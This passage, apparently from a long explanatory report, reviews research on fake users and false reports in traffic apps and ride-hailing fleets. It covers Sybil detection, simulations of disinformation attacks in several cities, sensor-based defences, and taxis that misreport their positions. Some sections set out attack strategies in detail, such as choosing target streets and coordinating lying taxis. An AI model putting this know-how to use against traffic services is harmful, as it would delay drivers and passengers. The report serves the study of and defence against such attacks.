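$T_k(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $k$ rounds, and $w_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between $u$ and $v$. After a few rounds, the server divides each account's trust by the total strength of its links and ranks the accounts by the result. The lowest-ranked accounts are the most likely to be fake.

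In an invented example, Anna, Ben and Carla have each met the other two five times, and Anna's trusted account starts with 100 units of trust. An attacker's phone has met Carla once and vouches five times for a fake account. After three rounds, the attacker's phone and the fake account together hold about 6 of the 100 units. Dividing each account's trust by the total strength of its links gives scores of 0.4 for the attacker's phone, 0.8 for the fake account and 2.3 to 3.5 for the three real users. Vouching for each other more would not bring the attacker's two accounts more trust from outside, because all of it has to come through the single weak link to Carla.

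The researchers tested the Wi-Fi step with two real cars on a highway. At about 65 miles an hour, 98 per cent of attempts succeeded when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and fewer than 10 per cent when they were more than 140 metres apart. They tested the rest in a simulation with 10,000 real users. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen fake account ranks below a randomly chosen real one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

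| Fake accounts | Attacker's real phones | Meetings with real users | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | up to 50,000 | above 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.90 |
| 3,000 | 500 | 60,000 | about 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 500 | up to 50,000 | as low as 0.5 |

An attacker with only one phone would have to drive a lot for little gain. At 100 meetings a day, 50,000 meetings would take 500 days. To hide 1,000 fake accounts completely, the attacker would need at least 500 phones on the road.

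The ranking is less useful for deciding whom to ban. The lowest score that the researchers report for 1,000 fake accounts and a single phone is 0.983, which means that an average fake account still ranks above 1.7 per cent of real users. In a service with 50 million users, that would be 850,000 people. The ranking should be more accurate on a real network with more links than on the simulated one, but a service would still have to treat low-ranked accounts cautiously. Wang and colleagues suggest giving these accounts' reports less weight and limiting their requests for information about nearby users, instead of removing the accounts.

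Small groups of fake accounts are also the hardest to find, and an attacker needs only one fake account on a quiet road. The defence would therefore work better against mass tracking and false jams on busy roads than against attacks on quiet roads.

### The cost to honest users

The Wi-Fi name is random and keeps changing, so strangers can't use it to recognise a phone. The map service, however, would gain a lasting record of which users had been near each other. That record may reveal more about their private lives than the positions the service already receives.

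Users would also have to let the app control their phone's Wi-Fi. Wang and colleagues expect the scans to use little battery, because each takes one or two seconds and users would need them only occasionally. People who refuse would have less influence on the traffic map and might temporarily lose the ability to see nearby users. New users would face similar limits until they had come near another user, usually on their first trip, though drivers in remote areas might wait much longer.

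The estimated cost to the attacker depends on each account that meets real users having its own phone. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos assume a stronger attacker, who can use one phone to broadcast and listen on behalf of any number of fake accounts. Their defence looks for this directly. In each round, the server picks half the phones in a small area to broadcast by Bluetooth and the other half to measure how strong the signals are. A signal's strength at distance $d$ is roughly $PK/d^{\alpha}$, where $P$ is the power of the sender and $K$ and $\alpha$ depend on the equipment and surroundings. For two listeners at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the same sender, the ratio of the measured strengths is

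$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The sender's power cancels out, so if $\alpha$ is 2 and the sender is 10 metres from one listener and 20 from the other, the first measures a signal four times as strong. Two accounts that produce the same ratios for many pairs of listeners are probably broadcasting from the same spot. The server gives such accounts penalty points and rejects those that collect too many. It then reviews the measurements the rejected accounts supplied, since an attacker may have invented some to incriminate honest users.

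In simulations of up to 100 people in a circle 70 metres wide, the method separated fake accounts from real ones even when 45 per cent of the participants were fake. It worked less well on small groups with few fakes. Participants use a different temporary name for each session and disclose only which area they are in.

But the method only works in a crowd, and it penalises anyone whose signal drops out. It would presumably flag the 99 phones in Weckert's cart, but it could also flag a family sharing a car. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would cross the circle in five seconds, so the check seems better suited to people registering on foot or in parked cars than to people driving.

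### Residents and through-traffic

Someone who wants to keep other people's cars off their street is a greedy agent, like the driver who invents congestion to clear a route. Filing a false hazard report is the easiest way to try, but the Waze tests suggest it has little effect. In the Technion study, reports filed by hand did not change Waze's routes, and in the Santa Barbara study, two passing drivers could remove a report. Any effect would come mainly from drivers who saw the warning and chose another route.

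Slow-moving phones, real or simulated, would affect the route planner. But a street busy with app users taking a short cut also has more phones reporting the true speed of traffic, so a resident could most easily fake a jam on a street that already had little through-traffic. After Weckert's experiment, a reporter for Tom's Guide wondered whether the trick would keep nearby roads clear, but thought users were unlikely to go to the trouble of buying, charging and placing the phones.

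### Map manipulation in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Söderhäll and colleagues wrote that they knew of no commercial navigation service that had introduced a way to prevent or detect fake users. In their simulation of the German city of Ingolstadt, fake users equal to 3 per cent of a service's users lengthened journeys by up to 20 per cent on average. They mention one existing check, in which the navigation service Sboing discards speeds that differ too much from the rest. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough false reports to form a believable group.

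Google Maps still relies on its users to correct reports filed by hand, and the alerts that failed to expire in October 2026 show that this system can fail even without an attacker. *Detecting Sybil and Fake Users in mobile crowdsensing systems* (Eryonucu, 2025) describes a KTH project, scheduled to run until March 2026, to develop a machine-learning detector of fake users for services such as Google Maps.

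Other recent detectors are designed for cars that communicate directly by radio and would be hard to adapt to a map service. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), whose test attacks include a simulated traffic jam, assumes that all of an attacker's fake cars transmit from the same radio chip. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) looks for fake cars by comparing their paths, an approach that usually assumes they move much like the real car that created them. A ghost rider on Waze has no radio signal to examine and no real car behind it, and its creator can give it any path.

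## How false traffic reports spread congestion across a city

A jam that fake cars create on a map causes real congestion only if many drivers believe it and the roads they take instead have little spare capacity. Both conditions held in Germany in May 2025, when the false motorway closures on Google Maps led to jams on smaller roads. According to CarSifu's *Google Maps causes 'chaos' in Germany by falsely reporting motorways closed* (2025), this happened on the first day of a long holiday weekend, when the roads were already expected to be crowded.

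That was an error and not an attack. For deliberate attacks on this scale, researchers rely on simulations.

### Why a false delay can shorten journeys

Suppose that 1,000 cars cross a town each morning by road A or road B. If $x$ of them take road A, the journey times in minutes are

$$t_A = 10 + \frac{x}{100} \qquad\qquad t_B = 15 + \frac{1000 - x}{100}$$

With accurate data, drivers choose road A until the two roads take equally long. This happens when 750 cars take A and 250 take B. Every trip then takes 17.5 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching. This state is called a Wardrop equilibrium, after the researcher who described it in 1952.

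Suppose the map adds a false delay of $d$ minutes to road A. Drivers switch to road B until the false time for A equals the true time for B, which leaves $750 - 50d$ cars on A.

| False delay on A | Cars on A | True time on A | True time on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 min (A looks faster) | 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 20.0 |
| None | 750 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 2.5 min | 625 | 16.25 | 18.75 | 17.2 |
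| 5 min | 500 | 15 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 10 min | 250 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 20.0 |

A small lie helps because the equilibrium was not optimal. Each extra car on a road delays every other car there by a hundredth of a minute. At the equilibrium, the total delay each extra car causes others is 7.5 minutes on road A but only 2.5 on road B. Drivers consider only their own journey times, so too many choose A. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) gives the same reason why total travel time is typically longer than necessary at a Wardrop equilibrium. A false delay of 2.5 minutes on road A works like a toll and moves just enough cars to road B.

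False reports can do little to shorten the average journey. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) explains that researchers measure the waste from selfish routing by the price of anarchy, which is the average journey time under selfish routing divided by the average under the best possible routing. Here it is 17.5 divided by 17.19, or about 1.02, so no lie can save more than 2 per cent. Falsely reporting a 15-minute delay, by contrast, empties road A and raises the average to 25 minutes.

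The gain is also unevenly shared. With a false delay of 2.5 minutes, the 625 drivers on A each save 1.25 minutes and the 375 on B each lose 1.25 minutes. The drivers on B would do better on A, so the benefit lasts only until they discover this. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) studies whether route recommendations could keep selfish drivers away from a wasteful equilibrium over many trips.

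### How many drivers have to believe the map

The table assumes that everyone believes the false report. Suppose instead that the false delay is 10 minutes and some of the 1,000 drivers know the true times, perhaps from another service. If 250 or fewer drivers believe the report, the average stays at 17.5 minutes, because informed drivers replace them on road A. The average falls to its minimum of 17.2 minutes with 375 believers, returns to 17.5 with 500, and reaches 20 with 750 or more.

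Informed drivers therefore protect everyone only if they move into the road space that opens up. Drivers who ignore the map and take the same road every day would leave that space empty.

### Ten streets in Chicago

*Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (Waniek, Raman and colleagues, 2021) simulates a full day of traffic in Chicago, with more than five million trips on about 235,000 one-way stretches of road. The simulated attacker falsely reports accidents or congestion at ten places, using text messages or fake road signs instead of a navigation app.

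The researchers showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident to find out how many might believe it. On a scale from 0 to 10, 89 per cent rated their likelihood of following its advice at 6 or higher. For a "road ahead closed" sign, 97 per cent of 1,000 people gave a rating that high. People may not do what they say in a survey, so the simulations covered cases in which 25 to 75 per cent of drivers believed the false information.

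In the simulation, every driver normally takes the shortest route by distance. Drivers who believe the reports take the shortest route that avoids all ten places, and the rest keep their usual route. Cars advance in one-second steps and slow down when the space ahead is full. Without an attack, the average trip took 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes the researchers derived from a national driving survey.

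The attacker must choose which ten stretches to target from more than $10^{47}$ possible sets. Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the most disruptive set is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The result holds even in a simplified model where cars never slow one another down, so the difficulty does not come from traffic jams. They also proved that finding the fewest targets for a given amount of disruption is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, which would give every NP-complete problem an efficient solution, no efficient method can guarantee an answer arbitrarily close to the smallest number.

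These proofs treat a targeted street as removed from the map, as if every driver believed the false report. They offer a city little protection because they concern finding the best choice of streets in the hardest possible networks, and an attacker may settle for a good choice.

Waniek and colleagues used a simple rule to make one:

1. Find the shortest path between every pair of junctions.
2. Target the stretch of road that lies on the most paths.
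3. Discard those paths and repeat until there are ten targets.

The rule for choosing targets needs only a street map and no traffic data. When half the drivers believed the reports, false reports about the targets it picked delayed 9.28 per cent of drivers and sped up 7.33 per cent. False reports about ten random targets delayed 5.49 per cent and sped up 5.57 per cent, so an attacker who chose targets badly would help about as many drivers as they delayed.

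Severe delays became much more common as more drivers believed the false reports. About 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer when 25 per cent of drivers believed them, and about 29,300 when 75 per cent did. Even the larger number is less than 0.6 per cent of all trips.

Drivers in this simulation do not react to congestion, so anyone who stays on a street that others have left meets less traffic. That is enough to explain the faster trips. Waniek and colleagues instead attribute them to Braess' paradox, a more complicated explanation in which closing a road can shorten journeys because selfish drivers had been overusing it.

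### Scattered and concentrated targets

When unrestricted, the rule picked targets all over Chicago. The researchers also confined it to the Loop, the central business district, to see whether an attacker could concentrate the damage. When 75 per cent of drivers believed the reports, the busier streets within 50 metres of a target gained about 6,500 vehicles a day in the Loop attack and 5,900 in the citywide one. At 100 metres, the gains were 2,300 and 5,300 respectively.

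The Loop attack's effect faded faster at first than the scattered attack's, but it remained considerable further out, up to 2 kilometres from the nearest target. Waniek and colleagues suggest that targets close together reinforce one another. The scattered attack, however, changed traffic across Chicago, while the Loop attack mostly affected the centre. Many streets in the Loop also became quieter, so the attacker could choose the district to disrupt but not the individual streets.

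Luring drivers to one place had a more local effect. In another simulation, a false text message advertised a sale at a downtown shop, and 10 per cent of the drivers who would have passed within a kilometre went there. The roughly 20,000 extra visits congested the area around the shop but hardly delayed trips that stayed more than a kilometre away.

The simulation does not model how a navigation app responds to traffic. Its drivers choose a route by distance at the start and keep to it however bad the jam, and the false reports stay up for 24 hours. Neither its normal traffic nor its traffic under attack is a Wardrop equilibrium. Drivers who could see the actual traffic on the detours would abandon the worst ones, which should reduce the hour-long delays but might spread smaller ones further. Waniek and colleagues used fixed routes because updating them every minute would take more than 100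 million recalculations for each simulated day.

### Attacks that learn from the traffic

Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, let drivers respond to congestion, but on a much smaller map. It is a standard test network based on Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way roads. The time to drive along a road is

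$$W = t_0\left(1 + b\left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{p}\right)$$

where $t_0$ is the time on an empty road, $n$ the number of cars on it, $c$ its capacity, and $b$ and $p$ are constants. If $b$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 2, a road filled to capacity takes one and a half times as long as an empty one, and a road at twice its capacity takes three times as long. Diverted cars therefore do the most harm on roads that are already full.

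At every junction, each driver recalculates the quickest route from the travel times on the map. The attacker can add false delays at each step, up to a fixed total for the whole network. A program learns by trial and error where to put them. A single program learns poorly when there are many roads, so the researchers divided the map into four districts. One program divides the total among the districts, and a separate program in each district divides its share among the roads.

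The learned attack raised total travel time by 50 per cent. It outperformed simpler methods by 10 to 50 per cent, depending on how much false delay the attacker could add. One simple method spread the delay in proportion to the traffic heading for each road, and in some tests this left drivers better off than no attack. As in the two-road example, the false reports moved traffic off roads that selfish drivers had overcrowded.

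The 50 per cent figure assumes that every driver relies on the false times and that the attacker knows the position and destination of every car, which is more than even a map service would know. It is best read as a worst-case estimate, which is what Eghtesad and colleagues wanted.

### False reports of clear roads

Showing a jammed road as clear may do more harm than showing a clear road as jammed. In *Vulnerability assessment of large-scale urban road network under emerging disinformation attacks*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both on a model of San Francisco with 18,002 road links and about 180,000 commuting vehicles. They calculated the Wardrop equilibrium, falsified the travel times of one, five or ten important roads, and recalculated the traffic, assuming that all drivers believed the false times.

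The researchers ranked roads in seven ways, such as by traffic volume or by the number of shortest paths through them. One of the more damaging rankings used the total delay an extra car causes, including the delay to other drivers. This delay also explains why road A was overcrowded.

The table shows the average change in total travel time over all seven rankings when the attacker falsified ten roads.

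| Time shown on the map | Change in total travel time |
|---|---|
| Time on an empty road | +3.252% |
| Halfway between the empty and true times | +0.962% |
| 10% below the true time | +0.015% |
| 10% above the true time | −0.001% |
| 50% above the true time | +0.205% |

The worst single attack made ten busy roads look empty and added 5.3 per cent. The two-road example suggests why. Road A already had too many cars, so making it look 5 minutes faster did as much harm as making it look 10 minutes slower.

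But the false reports in San Francisco also differed in size. On a road at twice its capacity, with the constants used above, reporting the empty-road travel time understates the true time by two thirds. The largest false delay Meng and colleagues tried overstates it by only half. The size of the false reports, rather than their direction, may therefore explain part of the difference in their effects.

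Meng and colleagues estimate that the worst attack would cost $79.26 million a year, assuming it succeeds on all 250 working days without anyone noticing. An average driver would lose about 43 seconds a day.

### Drivers who stop believing the map

People who repeatedly arrive late may start to distrust an app. Ka and Ukkusuri (2026) simulated this over 200 days in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*. From day 51 to day 100, an attacker made routes through ten central roads look faster than they were.

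The simulated drivers estimate journey times by combining experience with the map. Automated cars make up 10 per cent of the population and give the map a weight of up to 90 per cent. App users make up 60 per cent and give the map a weight of up to 70 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent rely mostly on experience and give the map a weight of up to 30 per cent. If a trip takes 10 minutes and the map shows 7, an app user who fully trusts the map treats this as new evidence that the trip takes $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 7 = 7.9$ minutes.

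Trust falls when a group's average error exceeds six minutes, and an inaccurate day counts five times as much as an accurate one. The next table gives the increase in total travel time during the attack on the Sioux Falls network, with and without this loss of trust.

| Reduction in the time shown | Trust stays fixed | Trust responds to errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
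| 70% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 65.3% | 5.6% |

Drivers stop trusting the map when the lies are large. At the highest setting, where the map shows a journey time of zero, delays peaked at 54 per cent before trust collapsed. A 30 per cent lie stays below the threshold at which drivers lose trust, and it did slightly more harm over the 50 days than the highest setting. A patient attacker would therefore do better with moderate lies.

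The harm is also greater when cars are automated. If trust stayed fixed, a 70 per cent lie would add 29.0 per cent to travel time with no automated cars and 66.5 per cent with only automated cars. If trust could fall, the increases would be 2.5 and 5.3 per cent. An automated car would need a way to notice when the map is repeatedly wrong, since there may be no driver to overrule it.

After the largest lie ended, traffic recovered at once, but drivers' trust took about 77 more days to recover. During that time, drivers would also discount true warnings, much as honest cars did in Kraus and colleagues' game. Ka and Ukkusuri chose the shares and trust settings for illustration rather than estimating them from real drivers, so the exact threshold and recovery time could be quite different on real roads.

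None of these simulations lets a driver who hears of a jam postpone the trip or take a train. Either choice would keep some cars off the detours.

### Training a detector against an attacker

A map service could try to detect false data before drivers lose trust in it. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026) trained a detector and an attacker against each other. The detector receives only the recent travel times on the map, some of them false, and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack, while a false alarm carries a fixed penalty.

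In each round of training, a new attacker learns to beat the current mix of detectors, and a new detector learns to beat the current mix of attackers. The researchers add both to the collection and calculate the best mix for each side. They repeat this until neither side gains much from another round.

Against the strongest attacker found in this way, the detector limited the increase in total travel time to 35 and 24 per cent on two artificial networks and to 38 per cent on Sioux Falls, where it did 14 per cent better than the best alternative defence. An increase of 38 per cent is still large, and an attacker that the training did not find might do more damage.

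Drivers in this study do not always take the route that looks quickest, to represent people who rely only partly on the app. But they all still base their choices on the false times, so the simulation leaves out drivers who know the true times and would fill the roads that others had left because of the false ones.

An alarm also helps only if the service has something better to use. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest past averages or trusted physical sensors.

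### Checking cars' reports against road sensors

Many roads already have wire loops and other fixed sensors, but these are sparse and often inaccurate. *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks* (Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) proposes using them to decide which cars' reports to trust. Each car reports its own speed and the speeds of nearby cars, which it detects with cameras or laser sensors.

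The method has four steps:

1. A model of traffic flow uses the sensor readings to estimate speeds on the stretches between sensors.
2. The server compares the cars' reports. Two honest neighbours should report each other, with matching speeds. If only one reports the other, they can't both be honest.
3. A logic program lists every group of cars on a stretch that could all be honest.
4. The server picks the group whose average speed is closest to the sensor estimate over a period of time. It then uses that group's speed instead of the sensors' less precise one.

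In an invented example, three honest cars report about 100 kilometres an hour, while a dishonest car and its five ghosts report 15. The sensor estimate is 80. The squared difference from that estimate is 400 for the honest group and 4,225 for the other, so the server records 100, even though the honest cars are outnumbered two to one.

Shoukry and colleagues designed their sensor method for attacks in which a real car falsely confirms that ghost cars are present. Honest cars can see the real car and report it, which connects the ghost cars to the honest network. This weakens defences that look for isolated clusters of fake accounts, such as Wang and colleagues' proximity graph. The sensor method also does not require a limit on the number of ghost cars.

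Shoukry and colleagues prove that if the sensors' errors average out to zero, the chosen group's expected error is no greater than that of the honest cars. If a group's speed is wrong by $e$ and the sensor noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference is $e^2 + \sigma^2$. The noise adds the same amount to every group's expected score, so the most accurate group still has the lowest score on average.

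The attacker must not see the sensor readings, because ghosts that could copy the noise in them would match the sensors better than honest cars do. A sensor that always reads too low would cause a similar problem, because ghosts reporting slightly slow traffic could look more accurate than honest cars.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation of Bologna's morning rush hour, based on real traffic data for more than 22,000 vehicles. They added cars that all followed the server's route advice. When 30 per cent of the cars reported to the server were fake, an unprotected server sent some of the added cars onto side roads, which became jammed. When 80 per cent were fake, it sent all the added cars there, and their trips took almost an hour on average. With the defence, most of these trips took a few minutes.

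Listing every possible honest group is slow because the number of combinations can grow as $4^n$ for $n$ cars on a stretch of road. A faster version takes a majority vote within each group, which cuts the growth to $2^n$, but it has no such guarantee and performed worse when 80 per cent of the cars were fake. Adding a few trusted vehicles, such as police cars, reduces the number of groups to check.

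Today's navigation apps could not use the defence as they are. A phone on a dashboard does not detect the cars around it, so the server would have no mutual sightings to compare.

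## Ride-hailing fleets misled by false positions and false requests

A ride-hailing server gives its vehicles orders rather than the advice a navigation app offers. Taxi drivers usually follow those orders because their living depends on it, and a driverless taxi has no driver to question them. The server relies on reports of where taxis are and where passengers are waiting. Researchers have studied false taxi positions in simulations. In Moscow and in San Francisco, false requests have made real cars converge on a single street.

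### Matching taxis to passengers every minute

The simplest way to run a fleet is to send each passenger the nearest free taxi, but this can waste a lot of driving. Suppose taxi 1 is 2 minutes from passenger A and 3 from passenger B, while taxi 2 is 4 minutes from A and 9 from B. Under this rule, taxi 1 goes to A and taxi 2 has to fetch B, so the two drives take 11 minutes in total. If taxi 1 goes to B and taxi 2 to A, they take 7 minutes.

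The server that Francos and colleagues simulated in August 2026 therefore looks for the cheapest match across the whole fleet. The cost of sending taxi $i$ to request $r$ is

$$C(i,r) = d(\hat{\nu}^i, \rho_r) + d(\rho_r, \delta_r)$$

where $d$ is driving time, $\hat{\nu}^i$ the taxi's reported position, $\rho_r$ the pickup point and $\delta_r$ the destination. The second term is the same whichever taxi goes, so it matters only when there are more requests than taxis and some passengers have to wait. Lei and Ukkusuri, in *Adversarial Booking Attack for Autonomous On-demand Mobility Services*, describe a similar method, batch matching, which companies such as Uber and Didi use.

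The simulated server repeats the calculation every minute. Until a taxi has picked up its passenger, the server can send it to someone else. Reassigning taxis is useful when reports are true, because another taxi may have just become free nearby.

Recalculating assignments every minute also gives a dishonest taxi repeated chances to be assigned the same passenger. Suppose an honest taxi is 3 minutes from a passenger who will wait 10 minutes, and a dishonest taxi elsewhere reports that it is at the pickup point. The server chooses the dishonest taxi because it appears to be 0 minutes away. A minute later the passenger is still there, the dishonest taxi reports the same position, and the server chooses it again. This repeats until the request expires, because the calculation ignores the taxi's earlier failure to collect the passenger.

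A single liar can also keep the honest taxi driving back and forth when two passengers are waiting. Suppose passengers A and B are at opposite ends of a street that takes 8 minutes to drive. Both will wait 10 minutes, and the honest taxi starts halfway between them. Each minute, the liar claims to be beside whichever passenger is closer to the honest taxi, or beside A if the distances are equal.

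| Minute | Honest taxi's distance to A | Honest taxi's distance to B | Liar claims to be at | Server sends honest taxi to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 min | 4 min | A | B |
| 1 | 5 min | 3 min | B | A |
| 2 | 4 min | 4 min | A | B |
| 3 | 5 min | 3 min | B | A |

The pattern continues until minute 7, when the honest taxi is 3 minutes from B and B will wait exactly 3 more minutes. The liar claims B again, A is too far away to reach in time, and both requests expire. Without the liar, the honest taxi would have picked up one of the passengers at minute 4.

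A server could catch this liar by detecting that its reported position keeps jumping the length of the street. Ahmad and colleagues' junction coordinator makes a similar check. Liars that move their reported positions less would be harder to catch this way.

### One liar among 36 taxis

Francos and colleagues simulated the area within 1,500 metres of the centre of San Francisco's financial district, which has 1,026 intersections and 2,300 one-way stretches of road. The ride requests follow patterns in the city's real taxi records. Each run covers two days, and the results are averages over 100 runs with different random demand. The fleet has 35 honest taxis and a varying number of dishonest ones.

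The liars know every waiting request and when it will expire, where all the taxis are, which taxis are honest, and how the server matches taxis with requests. They can also coordinate their reports. Their main constraint is a limit on how far a reported position may be from the real one, which they accept because bigger lies are easier to detect. In most tests, the limit is either a tenth or half of the network's diameter, which is the driving time between its two most distant points.

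Each minute, the liars choose their reports as follows:

1. They ignore any passenger whom no honest taxi could reach in time, since that request is lost anyway.
2. They claim as many different requests as their limits allow, with one liar at each pickup point.
3. If they have a choice, they prefer requests that an honest taxi is close to reaching.
4. If several combinations are still equally good, they choose the one that needs the smallest lies.

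A liar with no suitable target reports its true position. The liars never pick up passengers, so they are malicious rather than greedy.

One vehicle reporting false positions was enough to destabilise the fleet, both when it could claim to be anywhere and when there was a fairly generous limit on how far the claim could be from its true position. Under tighter limits, such vehicles were harder to detect, and groups of them still did lasting harm.

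The fleet's size helps explain why it was so fragile. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, which four of the same researchers first released in November 2025, shows where the figure of 35 taxis comes from. About 1.02 requests arrive each minute. On average, a taxi takes 17.62 minutes to reach the pickup point and 16.27 minutes to complete the trip, so each request occupies a taxi for about 33.9 minutes. Multiplying this by the arrival rate gives 34.57 taxis, which the researchers rounded up.

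By this estimate, the fleet has less than half a taxi to spare, so a liar that wastes even a little of the honest taxis' time could push the fleet past its capacity. The real margin is probably larger, because the estimate assumes that a taxi sets off from a typical place, whereas good matching usually finds one nearby. Even so, 35 taxis is the smallest fleet the formula allows, and a company with more spare taxis should be harder to disrupt.

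### What it means to destabilise a fleet

"Destabilise" has a technical meaning here, and it is much stricter than the everyday one. At each minute $t$, the cost is

$$g_t = |R_t| + |F_t|$$

where $|R_t|$ is the number of passengers waiting and $|F_t|$ is the number of requests that have expired since the start. The fleet is stable if the average cost per minute stays finite over an unlimited future.

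Every cancelled request adds to the cost again in every later minute, so even rare cancellations make the fleet unstable if they continue. Suppose one request expires each day and the taxis serve all the others. At 1.02 requests a minute, that is one failure in about 1,470 requests, a rate many taxi companies would consider good. But the count of past cancellations reaches 1,000 after 1,000 days, and the average cost grows with it, without limit.

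*Operational Reliability* proves that this is exactly what the definition measures. If there is a maximum $\bar{\eta}$ to the number of requests that can arrive in a minute and a maximum $\bar{w}$ to the time a passenger will wait, a fleet is stable if and only if

$$\sup_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[|F_t|\big] < \infty$$

The long-run average cost can be finite only if the expected total number of cancellations is finite. At most $\bar{\eta}\bar{w}$ passengers can be waiting at once, so the queue adds only a limited amount to the cost. The cumulative number of cancellations never decreases, so once its expected value exceeds some number $M$, it stays above $M$, and the long-run average cost is at least $M$. If the expected value grows without limit, the average cost is therefore infinite.

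The test is this strict because the length of the queue can be misleading. If one request arrives every minute, each expires after 20 minutes, and the taxis never serve anyone, the queue levels off at about 20 requests. An operator who monitored only the queue would find nothing wrong.

But the honest fleet probably fails the strict test too. The simulated demand is random, so surges of long trips that 35 taxis can't handle will keep occurring. Each surge causes some cancellations, and over an unlimited future their total has no upper bound. *Operational Reliability* acknowledges that rare surges or breakdowns may cause a system with a commercially acceptable failure rate to fail the test. In its four-day simulations of honest fleets, the average cost levelled off when passengers would wait as long as it takes to cross the network, but kept rising when they would wait only half as long.

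The simulations therefore provide evidence of persistent harm, but they do not establish the collapse that the word "destabilise" suggests. A fleet counts as unstable whether it loses one passenger a day or hundreds. With one liar among 36 taxis, cancellations kept accumulating over two days, while the comparable honest fleet had settled down.

### Keeping taxis to their first assignment

*Operational Reliability* compares reassigning taxis every minute, which can let a liar send honest taxis back and forth, with keeping every assignment fixed. Under fixed assignments, an honest taxi that is already on its way continues to its passenger. But a liar that wins a request keeps it until the request expires, even if an honest taxi becomes free nearby.

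The researchers also varied how much the lying taxis knew. The least informed see only the waiting requests, and each claims the one nearest to its true position, so several may waste their effort on the same passenger. Those that know about one another divide the requests. The best informed calculate which requests the server would give to honest taxis and claim those.

Liars who knew more generally did more harm, and the fleet that reassigned its taxis was especially vulnerable to the best-informed ones. These comparisons used extreme numbers of liars, between about 30 and 75 per cent of the fleet. They do suggest that hiding the positions of the company's other taxis from drivers would be a cheap way to limit the harm. It would not prevent the harm entirely, because liars without that information still caused cancellations.

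### Evidence from signals and from pickups

The monitor that Francos and colleagues propose removes a taxi when the evidence from either its signals or its pickups is strong enough.

The signal evidence for each reported position is a trust value between 0 and 1. The researchers calibrated it on two sets of recordings of real satellite-signal spoofing. One contains about 158,000 observations from a drone, and the other contains about 62,000 normal and 6,900 spoofed observations from ground vehicles. A statistical model learned to tell normal readings from spoofed ones by features such as signal strength and the number of satellites in view. The more carefully the attackers disguised their signals, the more the spoofed readings resembled normal ones.

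Honest readings had an average trust of 0.763, and three quarters of them were above 0.673. The monitor removes a taxi if its average trust over 67 minutes falls below 0.673, so it can't remove any taxi on this basis in the first 67 minutes.

In the simulation, average trust falls in proportion to the size of the lie:

$$\mu = (1-\Delta)\,\mu_{\text{honest}} + \Delta\,\mu_{\text{spoofed}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the reported and true positions, divided by the network's diameter. If a liar never misreports its position by more than a tenth of the diameter, its expected trust can't fall below $0.9 \times 0.763$, or about 0.687, even if spoofed readings have an average trust of zero. This is above the threshold, so the monitor would catch the liar on signal evidence only through random variation in the readings.

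The recordings come from receivers deceived by counterfeit signals. A taxi that misreports its position still receives normal signals, so the server needs an independent estimate of its position. The simulation uses the taxi's true position as that estimate, but a real server does not have it. Francos and colleagues suggest that other sensors or another trusted source could supply the estimate. Some robot teams use the direction from which a radio signal arrives.

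Pickups and missed pickups count for fixed amounts, whatever the size of the lie. Each taxi starts with one point in its favour and one against. Collecting a passenger adds 0.25 points in its favour. When a request expires, the last taxi assigned to it gets 0.25 points against it. Separately, any taxi that the server assigned to a request at any stage and expected to arrive in time gets 0.25 points against it if it didn't make the pickup. A taxi's trust is the share of its points that are in its favour, and the monitor removes the taxi if that share falls to 0.1 and there is enough evidence to be confident.

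A liar that never collects anyone reaches this level after 32 penalties:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 32 \times 0.25} = 0.1$$

If a dishonest taxi is the last one assigned to each request it blocks, it gets two penalties each time, so 16 requests expire before the monitor removes it. Evidence from pickups therefore accumulates slowly, and it is ambiguous because a traffic jam or a lost radio connection can also make an honest taxi miss its passenger.

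In the simulations, signal evidence exposed some lying taxis early, and pickup evidence exposed others whose lies were too small for the signal check to detect. Using both gave the lowest cost and left the fewest liars active in every setting tested. The combination rarely removed an honest taxi, and pickup evidence alone never did. Removing a liar does not reduce service, since it served nobody, but in a fleet this small, removing one honest taxi leaves 34, fewer than the 34.57 that the formula requires.

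### How a liar could stay in the fleet

The pickup rule also penalises some honest taxis. In the example with two passengers on a street, the honest taxi would get a penalty for each passenger, because the server had sent it towards both and expected it to arrive in time. Only the passengers it collects during the rest of the day protect its score.

A liar could protect its score in the same way. One pickup makes up for nine penalties, because a taxi needs only one favourable point in ten to stay above 0.1. A liar that occasionally collected a passenger and kept its false positions close to its real ones could probably stay above both thresholds. Francos and colleagues did not test liars that serve some of their passengers, but they call this an important subject for further work.

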